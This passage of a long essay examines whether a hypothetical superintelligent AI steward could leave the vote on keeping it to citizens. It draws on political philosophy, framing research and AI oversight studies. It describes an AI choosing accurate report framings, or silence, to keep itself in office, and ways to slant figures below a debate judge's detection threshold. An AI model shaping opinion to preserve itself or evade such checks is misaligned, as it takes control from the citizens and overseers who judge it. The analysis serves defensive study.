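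A steward could answer this by caring whether citizens understand its record but not how they vote. It would then have no preference between two equally clear drafts that led to different results, and so no motive for choosing the draft that wins 54%. But its reports might still come to favour it. Imagine that many countries have stewards, each with its own writing style, and that none of them cares about votes. Voters would keep the stewards whose styles happened to win votes and dismiss some of the others. After a few elections, most of the stewards in office would write in ways that helped them stay there.

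### Acceptance that power has produced

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a state's rule is more than domination only if the state offers its subjects a justification they can accept. Under what he called the critical theory principle, their acceptance does not count if the power being justified produced it. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, explains that this principle rules out circular trust. Williams imagined people who think their social system is just because their instructors told them so, and who accept the instructors' authority because they think the system is just. They may have no independent way to assess the instructors. A citizen is in the same position if she trusts the steward because she believes its results are good, and believes they are good because she trusts the steward.

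Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, gives the example of a patriarchal family that has taught its members to believe that "father knows best". Rossi argues that when the powerful shape people's beliefs in this way, they become judges in their own affairs. Any justification they offer is then suspect, whether or not it is true.

It is still unclear what "produced" means when the justification is true. The hypothetical report causes a citizen to believe that 170 of 200 programmes met their targets, and they did. If any causal contribution disqualified her belief, no government could tell people about its achievements without disqualifying their approval. But Williams once put the point more narrowly, writing about people who learn that somebody's power is "the sole reason" they accept a claim. A citizen who has watched her local flood barrier hold during a storm has another reason to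 think it works. A citizen who has only the report does not, even if the report is true, because she would have believed a false one just as readily. Her belief is true, but she needs to check it before relying on it to judge the steward.

Williams's principle is controversial. He was a political realist, who wanted to derive political standards from the nature of politics rather than from morality. Rossi recounts Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene's objection that a realist has no good grounds for the principle. They prefer the sociologist Max Weber's view that rule is legitimate if people believe it fits their values, even if the rulers helped create that belief. Rossi replies that people who understand their society only as its rulers present it can't tell whether those rulers are dominating them. This reply is especially convincing for a steward, which would control far more of the evidence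 than the rulers Weber had in mind.

Aytac argues that people's acceptance of a ruler can fail the test even though nobody has dominated them. Members of a group sometimes support a ruler out of a shared identity that comes from how the ruler treats outsiders. Suppose the steward takes a hard line with a neighbouring country, and many citizens come to accept its rule because they are proud of that policy. The steward's use of power produced their acceptance, but it used that power on the neighbour. Aytac concludes that the test detects weak grounds for belief, which are not always a sign of domination. This is not a serious defect for the citizens' purposes, because they are worried about weak grounds.

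A steward could get round the principle by choosing which further reasons to give people. It could hold open days at its 170 successful programmes and let visitors inspect whatever they liked there. The steward's word would then no longer be their sole reason for approving of it, because they would have seen the successes for themselves, but they would not have seen the flood gates.

### A power that nobody can check

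The philosopher Philip Pettit holds, as Aytac notes, that having arbitrary power over people is enough to dominate them, even if one never uses it. A standard example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The slave is still unfree, because being left alone depends entirely on the master's goodwill.

This does not obviously cover influence by true speech. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, including the deceptive or non-rational shaping of what people believe and want, but he does not count giving people reasons. So a steward that could only offer good reasons would not dominate anyone, however often it persuaded them. But any superintelligence able to write a fair report could also write a slanted one. If nobody could stop it or find out, its readers would depend on its goodwill as a slave depends on his master's, even if every report so far had been fair.

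This test does not make every persuasive person a tyrant. A charming friend could mislead us if he wanted to, but we can ask other people whether he is right, and we can stop seeing him. The steward's power is arbitrary because it lacks such checks, not because the steward is skilled. Citizens could therefore reduce its domination without making it less intelligent, if outsiders could open its files and publish replies. This gives the test a practical advantage over the others, because citizens can see whether such checks exist without working out how they would have voted after a different report.

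Good government does not make up for missing checks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, Pettit separates a state's justice from its legitimacy. A state is just if the social order it imposes promotes freedom from domination for all its citizens, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A steward whose laws protected everyone from bullying employers and landlords might be just but still illegitimate.

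A steward could meet Pettit's standard and still influence the result. An inspector looking for falsehoods and serious omissions would approve all ten fair drafts, and the steward could then publish the one that won 54%. Domination also doesn't settle whether a particular judgment is someone's own. A woman whose sister drowned in the flood may decide at the funeral how to vote, before reading any of the report. Even if the steward dominates her as much as anyone else, it did not shape that decision.

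### Can a judgment made on trust be one's own?

If citizens had to check everything for themselves, none of them could have a judgment of their own about anything complicated. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that it can be rational to believe something because an expert has good evidence for it, even if one has never seen the evidence and could not understand it. Scientists do this too, and Hardwig discussed a physics paper whose 99 authors had to rely on one another's work because none of them could have done it all.

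So a citizen could reasonably accept the steward's calculation that no affordable barrier would have saved the 40 people. But she would need good reasons to think that the steward was competent and truthful about this, and those reasons could not all come from the steward. Alvin Goldman, in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), listed five places where a layperson might look for them:

- the arguments that rival experts give
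- whether other experts agree
- how qualified people rate the expert
- the expert's interests and biases
- the expert's past record

The first four would help little with a steward. It would have no rivals of similar ability, and nobody would be qualified to rate it. Its stake in the verdict would count against it. Other AI systems might agree with it, but that would mean little if they had learned what they know from the steward. Goldman similarly argued that when a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, their agreement adds nothing to his word, however many of them there are.

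The steward's past record is more useful. Someone who can't follow the astronomy behind an eclipse prediction can still see whether the eclipse happens. Citizens could check ten years of the steward's tide and harvest forecasts in the same way. Accurate forecasts would give them good grounds to trust it about tides and harvests. They would learn much less about whether it is candid about its own mistakes, because it had nothing to lose by forecasting a tide correctly.

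A citizen who takes the facts on trust can still decide how much they matter. The steward can tell her that 40 people died, and she can decide how heavily their deaths and the six weeks of silence should weigh against the 170 successes. She could also ask the steward how to weigh them and vote as it advised, and she might have good reasons to think its moral judgment is better than hers. But if most citizens did this, the steward would be deciding whether to keep itself.

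### What citizens could find out without the steward

Citizens could run at least a rough version of every test themselves.

| Test | What citizens could do (invented case) | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Informed reflection | Give a random group a month with the public files, then compare its conclusions with those of ordinary readers | What is in the unpublished files |
| No-report baseline | Ask a random group that has not seen the report how it would vote | Whether the report changed people's minds for good reasons |
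| Sensitivity | Compare districts where programmes failed with districts where they succeeded, to see whether support differs | How people would have voted if the whole country had fared worse |
| Disclosure | Tell half the readers how the order and wording seem designed to affect them, and see whether they vote differently | The effects of devices that no human has noticed |
| Independent acceptance | Check the report against witnesses, death records and foreign satellite images | Whether the report is right about things that only the steward measured |
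| Non-domination | Find out who can open the files, publish a reply and carry out a dismissal without the steward's help | Whether the steward has ever used a power that nobody checks |

Tarsney thinks testing AI systems on people in this way is unrealistic on a large scale, because even one model would take thousands of hours and companies produce many versions of each, so he wants other AI systems to do most of the testing. But a country that votes on its steward once every ten years has only one report to test, and could spend thousands of hours testing it.

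Citizens could also measure how much the steward gains from its choice of draft. They could ask human editors to write another fair report from the public record, then give each version to a random group. If the true gap between the groups was eight points, about 600 people in each would be enough to detect it four times out of five. The test would measure only the effect of the report, because everyone in both groups would have lived under the steward for ten years.

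A steward that expected such an experiment could settle for a smaller advantage. Detecting a one-point gap just as reliably would take about 39,000 people in each group, and citizens might not go to that much trouble. But a steward limited to a one-point advantage could only change the result of a very close vote.

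## What could the steward do to leave the verdict to the citizens?

Suppose the steward has written four versions of the ten-year report. All four are accurate and mention the 40 deaths and the six weeks of silence, but they differ in what comes first and in how much space each subject gets. The steward predicts that 58% of citizens would vote to keep it after reading version A, 53% after B, 49% after C and 44% after D. It needs more than half the vote to stay, so its choice of version would decide the result.

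Instead of choosing a version, the steward could draw one at random for everybody. Versions A and B would keep it in office and C and D would remove it, so the vote would amount to a coin toss. Or it could draw a version separately for each citizen. A quarter of the public would then read each one, and about 51% would vote to keep the steward. Nobody would have chosen that figure, but it would still depend on the framing, because it is the average result of the four versions that happened to be in the draw.

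| Rule for choosing among the versions (invented figures) | Vote to keep the steward | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The steward picks | 58% | Keep |
| Its opponents pick | 44% | Dismiss |
| One draw for everybody | 58%, 53%, 49% or 44% | Even odds |
| A separate draw for each citizen | 51% | Keep |
| A separate draw, after somebody removes A as too flattering | 49% | Dismiss |

Most of the other practices the steward could adopt would transfer some of its discretion to someone else, so it matters who that is.

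### Leaving it to chance

If the steward picks at random among finished versions, it no longer chooses which one citizens see, but it still chooses what to write in them. Ivanković and Moles quote T. M. Wilkinson's view that a randomised layout leaves nobody "under anyone else's control", but they doubt that randomising often works. A doctor whose patient has asked for help can hardly frame the diagnosis at random, and it is unclear what a random layout for a park would be.

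They also point out that somebody must be able to reject a randomly chosen report. It might open with a library that opened late and leave out the flood, so a sensible country would let an editor reject it. But an editor who may reject harmful versions might as well reject useless ones too, and at some point the editor is designing the report again. In the invented case, removing one flattering version turns a narrow victory into a narrow defeat.

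The draw would be fairer if the steward's supporters wrote two of the versions and its opponents wrote the other two, because the steward could not then move the average by itself. Citizens would no longer share a single text to argue about, which is a drawback, but neighbours who compared their copies would see how differently the same record can be described.

### Fixing the format before the results are known

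Medicine offers some evidence that choosing the measures in advance helps. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large trials of heart disease treatments that an American government institute had funded. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main measure. From 2000 onwards, researchers had to register that measure before the trial began, and only 2 of 25 found a significant benefit on it. Other things may have changed around 2000, but the drop is what we would expect if researchers had been picking the measure that made their treatment look good.

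A legislature could do the same for the invented report. In the steward's first year, the legislature could decide that the report will open with deaths caused by government error, then give the share of programmes that met their targets, then the costs. Outsiders would set the targets. Ten years later, the steward would have no say over the order or the measures, because the law would fix both. If it had instead inherited a template it was free to change, it would be responsible for keeping it, just as James, the cafeteria manager, was responsible for a layout he could have rearranged but left alone.

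The steward should not help draft the format, however, because a superintelligence might predict in its first year which measures would make it look good in its tenth. It might also govern to do well on the measures and neglect whatever the report leaves out. And nobody can write a heading for something they haven't foreseen, so a format from the first year might well have a line for flood deaths but none for how long the steward took to admit its mistake. The legislature could leave part of the second page blank for matters that came up later, but then somebody would have to decide what goes there.

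### Letting citizens or opponents choose

A panel of citizens chosen by lot could put twenty questions to the steward, and the report would have to answer them in the panel's order. The steward would then have much less power to choose what the report covers, at least on subjects the panel can think of. But it would still write the answers, and in the land experiment, buyers misled most of the sellers who asked them exactly the right question. The panel would therefore need the right to ask again and enough time to notice when it should.

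Opponents would ask questions more persistently than a random panel would, but they have a stake in the verdict too. They might ask twenty questions about the flood and none about the 170 successes.

Letting opponents choose among the steward's versions would not stop it from deciding the outcome, because it can predict which version they will choose. Instead of offering A, B, C and D, it could write four accurate versions that would win it 52%, 53%, 54% and 55% of the vote, and let its opponents pick the lowest. If the opponents wrote the versions and the steward chose, they would try to write versions that all made it lose, but they would be much worse at predicting votes.

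The two sides could instead take turns striking out versions, as American lawyers strike out jurors. The opponents would strike out A and the steward D, leaving B, with 53%, and C, with 49%. The difference is small, but the choice between them still decides the vote, and the obvious next step is to print both.

### Printing competing frames together

The political scientist James Druckman tested this idea in "Political Preference Formation" (2004). He gave people several framing problems, including the one about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Some participants read a problem in one frame and answered alone, as in the original experiments. Others read it in one frame and then the opposite one. The rest discussed the problem in small groups before answering. In some groups everyone had read the same frame, and in others half had read one frame and half the other.

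People who saw one frame and answered alone showed the usual framing effects. Reading both frames, or talking to people who had read the other one, greatly reduced these effects and often eliminated them. Discussion helped less in groups where everyone had read the same frame, especially for people who knew little about the subject.

This is good evidence for printing "170 programmes met their targets and 30 did not", but weaker evidence about what the report should emphasise. The frames in the disease problem describe the same outcomes, whereas opening with the flood and opening with the successes draw attention to different facts. In "Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies" (2007), Dennis Chong and Druckman found that when frames of this kind compete, the strength of each frame matters more than how often people hear it. A steward that wrote both sides could put a strong case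 for itself beside a weak case against and still make the page look balanced, so its opponents should write their own case.

Printing both sides also halves the space for each, and equal space can mislead. If 199 of the 200 programmes had succeeded and the other had only run late, a page for and a page against would make an excellent record look doubtful.

One of the two pages must still come first. A random draw is a good way to choose, because neither order is harmful and nobody needs a veto. Half the copies could open with the case for the steward and half with the case against. Some American states rotate the order of candidates' names on ballots for the same reason.

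### Briefings from rival sides

Deliberative polls, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, combine competing frames with mixed discussion. The organisers invite a random sample of the public to meet, usually for a weekend. Participants get a briefing written or approved by a committee with members from rival sides. They discuss it in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the same survey before and after the event.

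The steward would control the briefing only through the facts it supplied, but that would still give it a lot of control. If only the steward measured how high the water rose, both sides would have to quote its figure, and the committee couldn't argue about facts it didn't have. The committee would therefore need the right to search the files, and engineers of its own to read them.

The rivals would also be badly matched if the steward wrote the case for keeping itself. Tight length limits would help, since AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. It would be safer still if the steward's human supporters wrote its case and the steward answered factual questions from both sides in public. Their case might be weaker than one the steward could have written, and a good steward might lose as a result.

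A few hundred people can deliberate for a weekend, but millions vote. Oregon has tried to address this problem for some of its ballot measures. About two dozen randomly chosen voters spend several days questioning both campaigns, then write a one-page statement that the state prints in its official pamphlet for all voters. The voters who read it have not deliberated, so they take it partly on trust, but the people who wrote it are voters like them and have no office to lose.

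### Publishing the predicted effects

A steward could also choose which version to publish but disclose how that choice affects the vote. It would publish A with a note that D is just as accurate but would win 14 percentage points fewer votes, and it would make D available to anyone who wanted to know why.

An experiment with a much cruder manipulator suggests that such warnings can work. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging people who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half saw labels on the chatbot's replies that named the kind of pressure it was using. They could click for an explanation and for the hidden goal that pressure might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of participants who saw no labels.

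The labels were accurate because the researchers took them from a plan in which the chatbot had to write down its tactic before each reply. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier agreed with them hardly more often than chance. The steward's equivalent of this plan is its list of drafts and predictions. If it publishes the list, readers learn something that outsiders probably could not work out from the report.

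Some of the 78% may have come from distrust of the chatbot, since participants who saw the labels also rated it as less reliable, less ethical and less well-intentioned. They were right to distrust this chatbot, but the experiment did not include an honest adviser, so it doesn't show whether labels would also have discouraged people from following good advice. A steward that admitted to a 14-point effect might lose votes it deserved, or gain some because people liked its candour.

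The predictions would also be forecasts of the vote, and publishing an accurate forecast can decide a close vote. The steward could reduce this problem by printing only the gaps between versions, so that readers would see how much the framing matters without learning which side is ahead. Citizens could also agree in advance on what to do if the predictions for fair versions fell on both sides of 50%, as they do here. They might hold the vote again after a month of public hearings. That would take more time, but they would know that the first result had depended on the wording.

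### A steward that cannot model its readers

All these practices leave the steward able to predict how citizens will react. Another approach is to build a steward that can't. *Behaviorist genie*, a page on the AI safety reference website Arbital, describes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that may not model minds in more detail than its designers have approved. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied behaviour without describing people's inner lives. Such an AI could be very good at physics and engineering but unable to work out how to manipulate its programmers.

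A steward built like this could not predict 58% for version A. Its choice of version would still affect the vote, but the steward would not control the effect, like the cafeteria staff who set out the food without thinking.

Barring the AI from modelling humans would be difficult and would make it much less useful. The designers would need a reliable way to detect when the AI was modelling a human, or anything that humans partly affect. Humans partly affect almost everything in a country, and a steward has to predict things like whether people will obey a flood warning or pay a tax. A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that anyone would accept such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety, and added that an AI that is safe only while it isn't thinking about people probably has something deeply wrong with it.

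The restriction might be more practical if it covered only the part of the system that writes reports. One part would govern, with full knowledge of human behaviour, and another would turn its records into two pages without knowing how readers think. But the part that governs would also keep the records, so it could slant them. And a writer that knew nothing about readers would write badly. It would not foresee that people will assume the warning was prompt unless the report mentions the six weeks, so it might mislead them by accident. Yudkowsky's proposal does allow approved models of people, so the designers might let the writer predict what readers will understand but not how they will vote. But a writer that can predict what readers will understand already has most of what it needs to guess their votes.

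### A steward with nothing to gain from opinion

If the steward can't help knowing how its report will affect the vote, its designers could try to ensure it has no incentive to use that knowledge. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to train such a system in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what that part should be like and deliberate action could easily harm it, and they give a person's political beliefs as an example. They want an AI that gets no reward for changing the delicate part.

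Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns it 1 point. The short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. To prevent this with penalties, the designers would have to think of every such act in advance. The method instead scores each plan as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way.

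In the steward's case, public opinion takes the place of the person on the path. The training would score each version of the report as if the vote would be the same, say 51%, whichever version the steward published. Version A would get no credit for its 58%, and the steward would have to choose on other grounds, such as clarity. This removes the motive for slanting the report but leaves the steward free to use whatever it likes for purposes other than winning votes.

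Removing a system's incentive to influence people doesn't stop it from influencing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated website that recommended articles to users, who grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the change in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But their tastes still drifted, as they did somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The researchers conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that careless actions are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already live with influences from many directions. That may be true of a person's basic outlook, but the vote in the invented case is not stable, since four fair reports produce results 14 points apart.

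If the person in the example falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. A steward trained like this would not try to convince citizens that the flood was unavoidable, but if they came to believe it anyway, its training would give it no reason to correct them.

### Can it care about understanding but not about the vote?

That gap relates to Byrnes's objection, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, that a good explainer has to care what people end up believing. He grants that an AI with no opinion about what people end up wanting fits our idea of non-manipulation well, but he would rather have an AI that acts like a disagreeable nerd and keeps explaining until you understand.

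The earlier reply was that the steward could care whether readers understand its record but not what verdict they reach. Its designers might reward it only for how well readers do in a quiz on that record. It would then have a reason to mention the six weeks and to correct a reader who thought the flood was unavoidable. Some readers would then care more about safety, as Byrnes expects, but the steward would have explained the flood just as carefully if doing so had won it votes.

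So an explainer need not care about the verdict, and the reply succeeds to that extent. But it depends heavily on who writes the quiz. If sixteen questions were about successes and four about failures, the explainer could best raise scores by writing mostly about successes. The steward therefore could not be allowed to set the questions, and citizens would again have to decide which parts of the record matter. They could use a panel or the rival sides for this, but each has its weaknesses.

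A steward that is purely indifferent to the verdict could also shift the vote considerably for a tiny gain in quiz scores. Suppose readers of version A average 16.1 out of 20 on the quiz and readers of version D average 16.0. A steward that cared only about scores would publish A, even if that moved the vote by 14 points. It would not have aimed to change the vote, but it would have treated the verdict as if it didn't matter. It would do better to count versions with nearly equal scores as tied, and to break ties by a rule the citizens had chosen beforehand.

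### A second AI that answers the first

Citizens could let the steward write what it likes and have another AI reply, so that the steward doesn't have the last word. Tarsney proposes "defensive systems", which would check AI-written statements and attach whatever context a reader needs to avoid being misled. Such a system might print the dates of the last ten flood seasons beside the steward's large-type line about the next one, and note that every steward would face it.

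Tarsney argues that a defensive system could compete with a stronger AI. It is easier to lead people towards what they would believe on reflection than away from it, because the evidence helps persuade them. A liar must also work to keep each lie consistent with the others, whereas true statements are already consistent. He adds that citizens could show the defensive system everything about the AI it monitors and tell that AI as little as possible about the defensive system.

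These advantages are smaller against the steward. The steward tells no lies, so it doesn't have to keep them consistent. Context also helps least when fair versions differ only in emphasis, because the context missing from version A is more or less version D. The defensive system also needs neutral training, for which Tarsney suggests using human feedback from a random sample of the population. After ten years of the steward's reports, that sample might no longer be neutral about the steward.

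AI debate goes further by giving the steward a regular opponent. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large test. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, before and after reading the arguments. For comparison, some heard from a single AI adviser instead, which argued for the false statement in half of the sessions.

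| What the human judges had | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate between two AIs | 41% | 58% |
| A single AI adviser | 51% | 49% |
| A debate, followed by a weighted vote among several judges | 46% | 65% |

The debate helped and the single adviser did not, which is a problem for a public that hears only from its steward. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes a likely reason. In earlier experiments, many of the judges' errors arose because a lone adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. But 58% is a modest score for a vote that matters, since guessing would have got 50%. When weaker AI models did the judging, debate brought no comparable gain in most settings. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop might have been chance. These models were right more often than the people, but they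 had known most of the answers beforehand. Citizens who let a weaker AI judge for them could therefore not count on the debate to correct its mistakes.

The steward would also be much further ahead of its judges than these debaters were. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments by Engels and colleagues, who compared four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four did worse as the stronger system improved.

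Debaters may also learn to persuade judges instead of informing them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests having the two systems work together to break a disagreement into simpler points that a weak judge can check. For example, whether the steward could have warned people sooner might depend on whether a certain reading was in its log on a certain day. This approach would be very useful for questions about the six weeks, but judges can't use a log to settle whether the flood belongs at the top of the report.

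Even a debate that always reached the right answer could still be slanted. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a form of debate in which one AI makes a long series of numerical claims and the other may challenge any of them. The judge checks a challenged claim by sampling, so it has to tolerate small errors. A debater can therefore shift every number slightly without losing. Each shift reveals very little about what the debater wants the judge to believe on some other matter, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

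Suppose inspectors can check any figure in the steward's report to within about 2 percentage points. The steward could raise all 200 programme results by 1 point, and no single check would reveal it. Holland and colleagues propose looking for errors that persist across many rounds. If the inspectors' own errors are independent, the average of 100 checks is accurate to about 0.2 points (2 divided by the square root of 100), so a consistent 1-point error would be detectable. This takes more work and detects only slant in the figures themselves, so it would miss a steward that reported every figure exactly but put the best ones first.

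### When both systems share a bias

In Carro and colleagues' experiments, both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Copies can argue opposite sides of a question they are given, but they may overlook the same things. Suppose the steward thinks privacy hardly matters and leaves its intrusive programmes out of the report. Its opponent may think the same if it learned about the world from the steward's records. Neither side would then bring up privacy, even in an otherwise thorough debate.

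If two systems each miss one important subject in ten and their blind spots are unrelated, both will miss the same subject only one time in a hundred. If their blind spots are identical, that rises to one time in ten, and the second system adds nothing. It may even do harm, because citizens who have watched a hard-fought debate are more confident that they have heard everything.

Citizens could reduce the overlap by having another developer build the opponent and by training it on records the steward did not write. They could also let people who complained about a programme put subjects on the agenda. Diversity among the judges also seems to matter. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar judges deliberate, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. But any opponent good enough to find the steward's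 blind spots would be close to a superintelligence itself, and citizens would then have two systems whose influence they could not measure.

### Saying nothing

A steward might decide not to publish a report. That would remove its choice of facts, order and wording, but it would also deprive citizens of their best source and leave them to rely on memory, rumour and whoever else wished to speak.

The steward can predict how silence will affect the vote, just as it can for any of the four versions. In the earlier example, a fair report would have won the steward 47% of the vote and silence 54%, so it stayed in office by keeping quiet. Asking human auditors to write the report doesn't leave the verdict to the citizens either, if the steward chooses the auditors and can foresee what they will say.

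Silence is easier to defend when someone else imposes it and sets the dates. British civil servants limit government announcements in the weeks before an election. A law could require the steward to publish its report six months before the vote and to say nothing about its own record in the final month, except in answer to questions. The steward could not then time good news for polling day, and some of the report's effect on opinion would have faded before people voted. But the law would need an exception for emergencies. If the steward had to warn people about rising rivers in the final month, the warning would also remind voters of the last flood.
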